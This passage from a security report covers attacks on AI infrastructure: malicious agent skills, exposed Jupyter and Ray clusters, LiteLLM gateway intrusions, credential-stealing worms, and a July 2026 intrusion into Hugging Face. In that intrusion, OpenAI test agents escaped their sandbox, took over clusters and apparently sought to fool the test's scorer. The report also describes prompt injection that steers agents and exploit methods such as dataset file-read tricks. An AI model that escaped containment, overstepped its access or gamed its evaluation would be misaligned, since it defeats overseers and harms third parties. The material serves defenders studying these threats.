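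Antiy CERT's figure is about twice Acronis's for each account. This may be because Antiy CERT counted each version of a skill as a separate package, including versions that ClawHub had already removed, but neither set of published figures shows whether it did.

None of these totals reliably measures how many different attacks there were. OpenSourceMalware found that the hightower6eu account published 28 copies of one fake updater, each with a few random characters added to its name. These would count as 28 skills, but possibly as only one attacker or piece of malware. The totals also overlap heavily, so they can't be added together. Later papers also repeat earlier figures. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), for example, cites Koi's 341 and 824, which adds no independent evidence for them.

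The number of infected machines is also unknown here. Antiy CERT found 60 packages from one account still online, with 14,285 downloads in total, but a download did no harm unless the person or the agent then installed the fake helper.

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own tool after the February reports. Between February and May, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked. Two posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake requirement as the first wave to deliver a new infostealer. Another hid its command in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The last two contained no conventional malware. One instructed the agent to recommend financial products through links that earned the skill's author a commission, and the other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that favoured its operator.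 OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

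## How are notebooks, training clusters and model gateways broken into?

Unlike the attacks described so far, which depend on a victim installing, loading or running something, an attacker can also break directly into a server that is already running. Notebook servers and training clusters run whatever code a colleague sends them, and a model gateway holds keys that a whole company shares. Their designers often assumed that only trusted colleagues could reach them, so many of these tools have no login when first installed. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists the notebook Marimo, the model server Ollama and the agent-building tools Flowise and Langflow among the products that ship without a login. If somebody connects such a server to the internet without adding one, a stranger can use it as its owner would.

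### Notebooks

When a user runs a notebook cell, the browser sends the code in it to the notebook server, which passes it to a kernel, a separate process that executes the code and keeps the results in memory. The kernel usually runs on the server's machine with the permissions of the account that started it. Jupyter's web interface also has a file browser and a terminal, so a visitor can read the data and run commands without opening a notebook.

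Jupyter normally creates a secret token at start-up and requires visitors to enter it. People turn this check off for convenience when they believe nobody else can reach the machine, but sometimes they are wrong. An attacker who finds an exposed server with the check turned off can get in without exploiting a software flaw.

In March 2022, Aqua Security observed an attack on a decoy server it had set up to study intrusions. The intruder entered through a Jupyter server with no login, opened a terminal, downloaded encryption tools and pasted in a Python script that encrypted the files and then deleted itself. There was no ransom note, so the attack may have been a trial run. In October 2023, Cado Security described Qubitstrike, a campaign against open Jupyter servers. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, searched for Amazon and Google cloud credentials, sent them out through Telegram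 and tried to reach other machines over SSH. In July 2025, Aqua reported Koske, malware that entered through a misconfigured JupyterLab server, arrived as code attached to pictures of pandas and installed cryptocurrency miners.

Research computing centres are harder to protect because they give many outside scientists access to supercomputers through Jupyter. They need to require logins, but an intruder with one researcher's password can still run code as that researcher. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), by Phuong Cao of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, classifies the dangers as ransomware, data theft, misconfiguration and the abuse of computing time for cryptocurrency mining. Cao also points out that traffic between the browser and the notebook server is encrypted and uses a fast-changing protocol, so the network monitors these centres rely on can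 detect little of what a user runs.

### Why Ray's makers would not call the missing login a flaw

Ray, an open-source framework from the company Anyscale, divides Python work among many machines, and AI developers use it to train and run models. To start a job, a user sends a web request containing a command to the cluster's dashboard. For years, Ray ran the command without checking who had sent the request. The program that the command starts can request processors on any machine in the cluster through Ray's scheduler, and its output appears in the dashboard.

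The security testing company Bishop Fox (2023) reported Ray's missing login as a vulnerability, along with other problems. Anyscale replied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). By then, researchers had filed five entries about Ray in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyscale had fixed four of the flaws but refused to treat the missing login as a vulnerability "or even a bug".

Anyscale reasoned that Ray is meant to run code for anyone who can reach it, so a flaw that lets such a person run code gives them no new ability. In its view, the network has to protect the cluster by keeping strangers out. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect the network. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

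Anyscale's argument describes the software accurately. A login inside Ray would not separate one colleague's work from another's, and an organisation that followed the instructions was safe from strangers on the internet. But that safety depended on every user reading the instructions and setting up the network correctly, and a great many didn't. Because Anyscale did not consider the missing login a flaw, there was also no corrected version to install, so a company that looked for danger by checking for outdated software would have found nothing to update.

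The disagreement has never been fully resolved. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is still labelled "disputed". Ray has offered login with a secret token since version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, but it is off by default. The CVE programme withdrew a new entry about that default because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*.

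### ShadowRay

Attackers had begun using open Ray clusters by late 2023. Oligo Security, which sells software that monitors running applications, disclosed the attacks in March 2024 and called them ShadowRay. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets from live AI workloads.

A different group started the campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe for Oligo. They noticed it in early November 2025, though it may have begun in September 2024. It went roughly as follows:

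1. The attackers sent a harmless job to many addresses. Any Ray server that ran it contacted an address the attackers were watching, and so revealed that it would accept commands.
2. They sent a real job to those servers. If it failed, the dashboard showed them the error message, and they corrected the code and tried again.
3. Their program asked Ray for a list of every machine in the cluster and scheduled a copy of itself on each one.
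4. Each machine then fetched new instructions from the code-hosting site GitLab every 15 minutes.
5. Infected clusters searched the internet for other open clusters and sent them the same test job.

Ray did all of this as designed. Its scheduler, which exists to spread work over a cluster, spread the malware equally well.

GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and they reappeared on GitHub five days later. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened another account within two hours. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its report the next day.

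One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they also took database passwords from the settings of running jobs. Another server was connected to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say, correctly, that attackers could have stolen models from such machines, but they do not report seeing any such theft.

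They also conclude that a language model wrote much of the attack code, because it contained tidy explanations and unnecessary messages. This is plausible but hard to prove from the code alone.

#### An attack that works behind a firewall

On 17 August 2026, CISA added another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. The flaw can affect developers who run Ray on a laptop, even if they have never exposed it to the internet.

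Saglam's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), written for Anyscale, explains the flaw. To block requests from web pages, Ray rejected any request whose browser label began with "Mozilla", as browsers' labels normally do. But Firefox and Safari let a page's script change that label. The attacker combines this with DNS rebinding, which changes the address behind a website's name so that the browser treats the site and the Ray server on the laptop as the same place. The page can then send Ray a job. Visiting a malicious page or seeing a malicious advertisement is enough. The attack fails in Chrome, which doesn't allow the label to be changed.

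Ray version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw nine months before CISA's warning. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reports that attackers can also use it against other Ray servers on a nearby network. There is little public evidence that attacks have succeeded. GajShield's *CISA adds one known exploited vulnerability to catalog* recounts that the security ratings company Bitsight saw a botnet called RondoDox attempting the attack, but its requests carried a label beginning with "Mozilla", so Ray would have rejected them. CISA may have had better evidence from elsewhere.

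Saglam strongly recommends the token login, which would stop this attack even if every other check failed. Anyscale says it is working to make the login the default, a change from its position in 2023.

### PCPJack

ShadowRay's operators wanted computing power. PCPJack, which researchers at the endpoint security company SentinelOne found on 28 April 2026, steals credentials and does not install a cryptocurrency miner. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* calls it a worm. It breaks into servers directly rather than publishing infected packages as Shai-Hulud did.

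The name comes from its first action, finding and deleting tools left by TeamPCP, the group behind the March attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. It reports to its operator whether it has replaced a TeamPCP infection. It then searches the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It also searches the history of code repositories for deleted secrets, so a developer who removed a key from a file but never revoked it is still at risk.

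To find new victims on the internet, PCPJack downloads lists of website names from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that AI developers use for training data, and tries to exploit five known web software flaws on those sites. It also scans the address ranges of large cloud providers for open Ray, Docker, Kubernetes, Redis and MongoDB services. When one responds, PCPJack scans the whole block of 256 addresses around it.

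The worm's next step depends on the service. On a Ray cluster, it submits a job that collects credentials and installs another copy of the worm. It also infects Docker and Redis servers and spreads from them. It steals secrets from Kubernetes and MongoDB services exposed to the internet but doesn't infect them.

Once inside a company, the worm looks for the same services on the internal network and tries stolen SSH keys on every machine it can find. It may therefore compromise an internal Ray cluster that can't be reached from outside, even if it entered through the company's website. A private network may not be enough protection, because every machine on it can submit jobs to Ray.

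The same attacker's server held a second set of tools, which also searched for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. SentinelLABS suspects that the operator once belonged to TeamPCP because the targets resemble the group's earlier ones, but says it has no evidence to distinguish a former member from someone who only knows the group's methods. SentinelLABS doesn't say how many victims there were.

### Model gateways

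In March and October 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM's users by publishing infected releases. In the break-ins described here, attackers targeted gateways that companies were already running, so they needed no infected software.

In August 2026, Microsoft, which sells security monitoring as well as cloud services, described intrusions into three kinds of AI server. In one case, Microsoft has high confidence that the attacker entered through the exposed web interface of a LiteLLM gateway, probably by combining two flaws. LiteLLM's function for testing a new MCP server before saving its settings ran any command those settings contained. The function was meant only for logged-in users, but a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM is built on, could let someone bypass the login.

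The attacker's command ran as part of the gateway and could read its environment variables. These held the keys for the model providers, the password for the gateway's database and the master key, which controls the gateway and can issue more keys. The malware picked out the valuable entries and sent them out, trying three programs in turn in case the server lacked one or blocked its traffic.

It then logged in to the gateway's database with the stolen password and copied the tables that describe models and virtual keys. The gateway issues a virtual key to a team or an application so that its users never handle the provider's real key. Companies use virtual keys to limit the damage from a leak, but an intruder who controls the gateway gets both the virtual keys and the real ones.

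The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner and added an SSH key to a service account. If a company had replaced every stolen provider key but missed the added SSH key, the attacker could still have logged in.

In the other two cases, the attackers adapted their methods closely to the software they found. RAGFlow, a system for answering questions from a company's documents, lets administrators enter provider keys through a settings page. The intruder changed the program so that it sent out a copy of each key as someone entered it. Replacing the old keys through that page would have given the intruder the new ones. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, the attacker probably bypassed the login and created a workflow containing malicious commands. The workflow could read the settings of other containers on the same machine, including their passwords.

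Microsoft does not name the victims, say how many there were, or report whether the attackers used the stolen provider keys. Its account is still stronger evidence than a scan because it is based on records of commands that ran on compromised machines.

#### What decoy servers recorded

For 90 days, Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM and other AI tools. Some attackers used the same MCP test function to run a command that started a miner and then returned a correct reply, so the test appeared to succeed. Others queried the running LiteLLM program for its master key, because the key was in memory and not in any file on disk. An ordinary password-stealing tool would not look there, so somebody had studied LiteLLM's code.

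Attackers also tried a version of prompt injection on servers that run AI agents. Wiz did not capture the text they sent, but based on what the servers did, it believes the text told the agent to contact an address the attackers controlled. If the agent did so, the attackers knew it could run commands and followed with a miner.

LiteLLM can test its connection to a model provider by sending a request with the provider's key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes attempts to make this test send the gateway's master key to an attacker's address instead. The attack works on gateways that use the example master key from LiteLLM's documentation. It also works on gateways with no master key set, which accept any request and can still leak other keys.

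Companies have little time to install patches. LiteLLM disclosed one flaw on 6 April 2026, and honeypots recorded the first related attack attempts the next day, according to Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server*. In another case, a patch had been available for ten weeks when attackers began exploiting the flaw in July, one day before its public CVE entry appeared. They may have worked out the flaw from the patched code.

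Attackers also target other AI servers. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow, a tool for recording training experiments, to make the server request internal addresses and reveal cloud credentials. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes intruders using gateways to mine cryptocurrency. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, Amazon used decoys in November 2026 to catch attackers searching for API keys on LiteLLM and on Dify, a tool for building AI applications. The attackers were using ARTEX, the agent that had built the fake Llama model.

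Decoy servers are good evidence of what attackers try and how soon, but they can't show how many real companies were broken into. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* counts nearly 10,000 attack attempts on decoys. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 sessions that Pillar Security recorded on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign to resell access to other people's models. One automated scanner can produce thousands of attempts, and the decoys held nothing of value.

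### How many servers are exposed?

The best count of gateways comes from Wiz's February 2026 scan of LiteLLM servers on the public internet. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) gives the detailed figures. Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to count Ray servers. Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593* gives a much higher number for Ray, reproduced from an automated post by FOFA, a similar search engine.

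| What was counted | Number | Source and date | Did the count test the login? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public LiteLLM gateways | 3,074 | Wiz, February 2026 | Yes |
| Of these, gateways that accepted the default master key | 294 (9.6%) | Wiz, February 2026 | Yes |
| Of those 294, gateways that needed no login at all | 191 | Wiz, February 2026 | Yes |
| Public Ray servers | Over 230,000 | Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025 | Not for the whole count |
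| Search results for Ray dashboards | Over 1 million | FOFA, August 2026 | No |

In Wiz's scan, 294 public gateways, about one in ten, accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's documentation. On versions before 1.82.0, anyone with that key could take full control of the gateway's container with a single request. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a separate flaw that let strangers use the MCP tools of hundreds of public gateways, so even a strong master key did not fully protect a gateway.

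The Ray figures are much less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the number of exposed servers had grown from a few thousand, but a caption in the same report describes tenfold growth, which would mean it started at 20,000 or more. They acknowledge that some of the 230,000 are decoys, without saying how many, and that they confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. But Ray had no login of its own at the time, so any real Ray server in the count would have accepted jobs from anyone unless its owner had put some other barrier in front of it. FOFA's figure of a million is more than four times as high, but it counts raw search results, so it is a poor guide to the number of separate clusters.

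An exposed server is one that strangers can reach. It may still require a password, and if it doesn't, attackers may not have found it yet. Wiz advises companies to treat any AI server that is on the internet without a login as already compromised. This is sensible for the owner, who loses little by replacing the keys, but it would be a mistake to report the 191 exposed gateways or 230,000 exposed clusters as hacked.

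A server missing from these scans is not necessarily safe. The browser attack on Ray reached laptops that search engines could not detect, and PCPJack attacks internal clusters from machines it has already infected.

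## How did a malicious dataset open Hugging Face's internal systems to an intruder?

Hugging Face opens strangers' files as part of its normal service, unlike notebook servers and Ray clusters, which run strangers' commands when their owners leave them open by mistake. In July 2026, intruders exploited this with an uploaded dataset and gained administrator access to several of the company's internal clusters. The intruders were AI agents running on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI was testing for their ability to hack.

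Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and published a much fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI followed with a technical report in August. The two companies agree on the main steps but not on every detail.

### Why Hugging Face opens uploaded datasets

A dataset's page on Hugging Face can show the first rows as a table and let visitors search the data without downloading it. To offer this, Hugging Face has to open the files itself, using programs called workers that automatically read uploaded datasets and convert them into a form the website can display.

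Reading a dataset can be risky because some formats contain directions as well as data, such as where to find a missing part, and the program reading the file has to follow them. A worker that reads uploaded datasets therefore carries out instructions from anyone who can upload one, and it does so on a production machine that holds some of Hugging Face's own credentials.

On 10 July, one of the agents found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others. All the tokens had upload permission, so the agents could upload their malicious dataset without registering an account.

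### A dataset that pointed to the worker's own files

HDF5 is a file format for large collections of numbers, such as scientific measurements. An HDF5 file can hold the numbers, or it can describe them and name another file that holds them. For example, a weather researcher might publish a small HDF5 file that refers to a separate file of rainfall readings. Software that opens the first file then fetches the readings from the second.

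The agents' file instead pointed to files on the worker's own disk. One was the file where Linux lists a running program's environment variables, which here included secrets and tokens. Forkast explains that the worker read the contents and returned them as rows of the dataset, so the agents could collect the secrets by requesting a preview. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent uploaded the dataset at 04:35 UTC on 11 July and received the worker's environment variables three minutes later. By 05:04, the agents were sharing working credentials for Hugging Face's systems.

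Hugging Face had a defence against a related attack. Programs on a rented cloud machine can get temporary credentials from an internal web address called the metadata service, and attackers often try to make a server request those credentials for them. Hugging Face's data loader checked web addresses in a dataset against a list of permitted ones, and Elastic reports that this check blocked the agents' earlier attempts to reach the metadata service.

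The check did not apply to local file paths, however, because they are not web addresses. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the list as covering remote destinations only, so it did not restrict what the worker could read from its own disk.

### A template that ran as code

The first flaw exposed secrets and the worker's source code to the agents but did not let them run commands. The source code may have helped them find the second flaw.

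A large dataset can consist of thousands of pieces stored in different places, with a small index file that lists them. To avoid repeating a long address for each piece, the index can use templates written in Jinja, the same language as chat templates. Hugging Face's workers evaluated these templates without a sandbox, so Python code in a template could run on the worker. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, about eleven and a half hours after the first file read, an agent used such a template to run a command on a worker. OpenAI also describes a third weakness: a different HDF5 file made a worker return a piece of its memory.

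In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described both of the main flaws as ways to run code and called the first a "remote-code dataset loader". It corrected this in its 27 July timeline, saying that the first flaw only disclosed files. The difference matters for defenders because a company that watched its workers only for unexpected programs would have seen nothing until the afternoon, eleven hours after the agents obtained working credentials.

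### From one worker to several clusters

Once the agents could run commands, they installed a script that fetched new instructions every five seconds from a public Hugging Face dataset and uploaded the results there. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

The times in this table come from OpenAI, except for 19:53, 22:43 and 14:14, which come from noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline.

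| Time (UTC) | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A worker returns its own environment variables as dataset rows |
| 11 July, 16:07 | A template runs the agents' first command on a worker |
| 11 July, 19:53 | The agents create a container with access to its host machine's whole disk |
| 11 July, 20:18 | They find a key to the company's private network |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several clusters |
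| 12 July, 22:59 | A machine they control outside the company joins the private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | They download private source code |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |

The agents could now reach the metadata service, which they couldn't that morning, because Hugging Face's check applied to addresses in datasets and a command on the worker could bypass it. The service returned temporary credentials for the machine running the worker. According to noze, the agents used these to request more tokens from Kubernetes. They then created a privileged container and took control of the whole machine.

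The intruder's biggest step depended on a configuration mistake. Hugging Face managed access to its Kubernetes clusters through a shared connector, and had accidentally given the connector's account the highest level of permission. Anyone who stole that account's credential became an administrator of several clusters at once. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's admission that it "had wrongly provisioned that broker", meaning the connector.

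By noze's account, the agents reached this point quickly:

22:43 − 16:07 = 6 hours 36 minutes after their first command on a worker

OpenAI places the theft of the connector's credential later, shortly before midnight, and says it initially gave read-only access. Early the next morning, the agents created a privileged container in another cluster, which showed they could also make changes. OpenAI says they went from one worker to administrator and machine-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Both figures start from the first command, but the agents had already been reading the worker's files since before dawn.

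### How far the intrusion went

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from the campaign, according to its interactive replay, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. It sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Nearly 44 percent of the actions took place on 11 July. The actions span four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing and were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half.

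Most of the actions achieved nothing, so the number measures effort and is a poor guide to the damage. It is also a minimum. Investigators identified the actions mainly from logs on a machine outside Hugging Face that the agents had used as a base, then matched them with the company's records.

Hugging Face identified five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. At first it said these contained solutions to the tests the agents were taking. Its later wording, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the tests. OpenAI's report describes agents reading rows from private datasets, including ten rows from a dataset for evaluating models, but doesn't make clear whether those datasets were among the five.

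*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the agents reached more than the five datasets. They also read an internal database and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and staff messaging system. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze, Hugging Face's network records rule out a bulk copy of the database, and nobody found that the agents had written to it.

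The agents also had permission to change Hugging Face's source code. OpenAI reports that they modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated job on a CI runner. According to noze, Hugging Face's own review had found no unauthorised commits or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later report. OpenAI and Hugging Face agree that no malicious change reached a published package or container image.

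### OpenAI's models, and why the route matters for malware

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards and was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages.

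Hugging Face believes the agents attacked it to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices, reaches a slightly different conclusion, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It also found that about 700 agents took part, coordinating through an improvised message board.

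No criminal group was behind the intrusion, and OpenAI did not intend its models to attack anyone, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. Schneier on Security asks why the company does not face charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped.

The route still matters because any criminal with a Hugging Face account or a stolen token could have uploaded the same two kinds of dataset. The datasets exposed the secrets that infostealers look for. A criminal with the same access to source code would have had a good chance of starting a supply chain attack. The October attack on LiteLLM involved a similar abuse of a company's build system.

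The agents also stored stolen material in two public Hugging Face repositories, where anyone could have copied it. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) catalogues 544 objects from these repositories, including a temporary Amazon cloud credential that still worked for several hours after the upload and a database credential with no expiry date. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party, and there is no public evidence that anyone else used them.

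HiddenLayer also found tools that went well beyond a search for test answers, such as one that examined stored copies of hard drives. In its view, this toolkit could not be distinguished, from the files alone, from that of an attacker with much broader aims. Its evidence covers only two repositories and less than nine hours, but those hours include the most active part of the intrusion.

### An alert that came over a weekend

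The agents broke in on a Saturday. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and says this system exposed the attack by connecting several alerts. But nearly 58 hours passed between the first file read and the last recovered action, so detection did not lead to a quick response.

noze writes that several security tools raised alerts but nobody connected them during the attack, while Delinea writes that Hugging Face's system connected the alerts correctly but failed to escalate them. Delinea's version fits better with Hugging Face's first disclosure. In either case, the alerts did not receive a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the alerts that weekend did not reach one that quickly.

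OpenAI noticed even later, and began investigating on 19 July after an alert about activity on its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because an intruder had used them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

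### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had done and which credentials they had taken. Reading more than 17,000 recorded events by hand would have taken too long, so its staff turned to leading commercial models. They had to include real attack commands and malicious code in their requests, and the providers' safety filters blocked them.

According to noze, the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. A filter of this kind can't easily distinguish an investigator who wants to understand an exploit from an attacker who wants to improve it, because both may send exactly the same text.

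Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching an outside provider. The model helped decode the data the agents had stolen, which they had split into pieces, compressed and scrambled with a key. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data. Without the decoding, Hugging Face might have missed many of the credentials it needed to replace.

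The attackers faced no such restrictions because OpenAI had turned off its own filters for the test. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident, but it did not argue against safety filters in general. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders more access to its models' security capabilities.

### A new kind of attacker or an ordinary flaw?

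OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and describes the abilities they showed as "a critical shift". OpenAI has an interest in this reading, because its failure to contain the agents is easier to excuse if the attacker was unprecedented. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) instead sees the incident as a failure of ordinary security practice. Horatau mainly criticises OpenAI's test environment, in which supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service with network access.

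*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* includes extracts in which Hugging Face lists its own weaknesses as unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The company concedes that a capable human could have found and exploited all of them. The workers read untrusted input and followed directions in it, a mistake web developers have been making for decades. Neither dataset trick required a worker to understand language or make a decision, so this was not prompt injection or any other attack specific to AI.

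HiddenLayer found that the agents wrote the same login procedure at least three times and used one exploit on six copies of the same service within six minutes. A human attacker would rarely duplicate so much work, but it took the agents very little effort. When one path failed, they tried others, and a few of their thousands of attempts were enough.

This makes partial defences less useful. Blocking the metadata service might have discouraged a human intruder, or at least delayed one by a few hours, but the agents moved on to local files. Hugging Face's controls also blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but the agents still obtained one secret object containing 136 keys.

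The ordinary flaws better explain why the intrusion was possible, and the agents' speed and persistence explain why it went so far in a weekend. The agents might still have broken in if Hugging Face had fixed these flaws, since they had already found a previously unknown one in OpenAI's package server. But a correctly configured connector would have kept one stolen credential from giving access to several clusters, whoever had stolen it.

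One test of unusually capable models with reduced safeguards can't show how often such attacks will happen. But criminals already use agents such as ARTEX to steal credentials, and they can upload a dataset without an agent.

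## What do attackers steal, and what do they destroy?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about a test, but most attackers want money. Much of what they can steal from an AI developer makes money only indirectly. A publishing token, for example, is worth little until somebody uses it to infect other people's machines.

| Target | What attackers use it for | What the victim can undo |
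|---|---|---|
| Publishing tokens | Spreading malware under a trusted name | Revoking the token stops new releases, but machines that installed an infected one stay infected |
| Cloud credentials | Reaching storage, databases and more machines | Revoking them works unless the attacker has already created new accounts or keys |
| Model-provider keys | Running models at the victim's expense, or selling access | Revoking the key stops the use, but the bill remains |
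| Computing power | Mining cryptocurrency | Removing the miner ends the loss |
| Training data, model weights and source code | Selling them, copying them or demanding a ransom | Nobody can recall a copy, but a backup can replace deleted files |

The first three are short strings of text. Malware can collect hundreds of them in seconds and send them out in one small file, which helps explain why nearly all the malware in these campaigns looks for them first.

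### QLNX: a trojan for developers' machines

Quasar Linux, or QLNX, is a remote access trojan that mainly steals cloud credentials and the tokens developers use to publish packages. Trend Micro's *Quasar Linux (QLNX)*, published in May 2026, reports that the trojan reads files containing login data for npm, PyPI, Git, GitHub, Amazon's cloud, Kubernetes, Docker, Terraform (a tool for setting up cloud machines) and Vault (a store for secrets).

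QLNX can also steal passwords that are not in any file. It inserts itself into the part of Linux that checks logins and records each password as someone enters it. It can then use stolen SSH credentials to run commands on other machines. Trend Micro counted 58 commands that QLNX supports, including ones that record keystrokes, take screenshots and route the attacker's traffic through the infected machine.

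Trend Micro's list of QLNX's targets doesn't name any model providers. But QLNX also takes environment files, where developers often keep model-provider keys, so it can steal those keys without looking for them specifically.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that it is unclear how QLNX reaches its victims. Masiero notes in *QLNX* that Trend Micro cites no specific case of damage. The sample's self-reported version number, 1.4.1, suggests that someone has been developing it for a while, but the published evidence concerns only what it can do.

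### ChainDrop: a worm that also searches AI tools

There is better evidence that ChainDrop, the npm worm of August 2026, ran on real companies' machines. Unit 42 found that it searches for much the same credentials as QLNX, as well as cryptocurrency wallets and the settings and login data of AI coding assistants. These settings can contain API keys and passwords for the services an assistant uses.

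ChainDrop also changes the settings of two coding tools so that it can run again later. VS Code then starts the worm whenever the developer opens the project, and Claude Code is set to start it at the beginning of each session. Because the tools run the command automatically, ChainDrop does not have to get a language model to follow its instructions, as SANDWORM_MODE did. In the version Unit 42 analysed, the Claude Code method fails because the attacker put a file in the wrong folder.

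The worm can share a stolen GitHub token with other copies of itself by publishing it in a public commit message, the note that describes a change to code. The token is lightly disguised and appears next to a fixed phrase. Other copies search GitHub for the phrase and use any tokens that still work. Anyone else who knows the phrase could collect the tokens too, so the victim may soon face more than one attacker.

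ChainDrop steals nothing if it runs in the release job of the JavaScript library for OpenSearch, a search engine. Instead, it would use the job's identity to publish an infected version of the library with a valid provenance attestation. Unit 42 never saw this happen.

#### What ChainDrop is known to have done

Unit 42 detected the worm running in ten environments. In one of them, it started from a developer's code editor and requested the developer's token through GitHub's command-line tool. After the operator moved to a new server on 4 August, Unit 42 saw connections involving victims' networks on four continents within about 19 hours.

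Unit 42 also found 453 public GitHub repositories that matched the worm's method of storing stolen data. They belonged to only five accounts, which Unit 42 calls candidate victims because it had not confirmed them. The oldest repository dates from 11 May, eleven days before the operator registered ChainDrop's web addresses, so some may come from an earlier worm of the same family, which used the same label.

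Victims may never learn exactly what they lost. The ChainDrop worm encrypts stolen data before sending it to the operator's server, so a company can see from its network records that data left and roughly how much, but only the operator can read it. Cautious victims have to replace every credential the worm could have reached. The worm can also run any new code that the server sends back. The server returned nothing when Unit 42 sent it dummy data, but that test doesn't establish whether any victim received more malware this way.

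### How stolen model access becomes money

A thief can use a stolen model-provider key or sell access to it at a discount. A reseller can pool stolen keys behind a server that works much like a model gateway and give each customer a separate password. When a provider blocks one key, the server switches to the next, and customers may not notice.

A startup with three developers in Mexico learned how large the bill can be. Techzine reports that somebody used its Google key to run up $82,314 in charges over two days in February 2026, mostly on Gemini models. The startup normally spent about $180 a month on Google services:

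82,314 ÷ 180 ≈ 457 months, or about 38 years of normal spending

TechRadar describes two similar cases from research by CloudSEK. A solo developer revoked a key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but Google's billing system had lagged and the charges had already reached $15,400. A Japanese company faced about $128,000 in charges even though it had restricted which internet addresses could connect.

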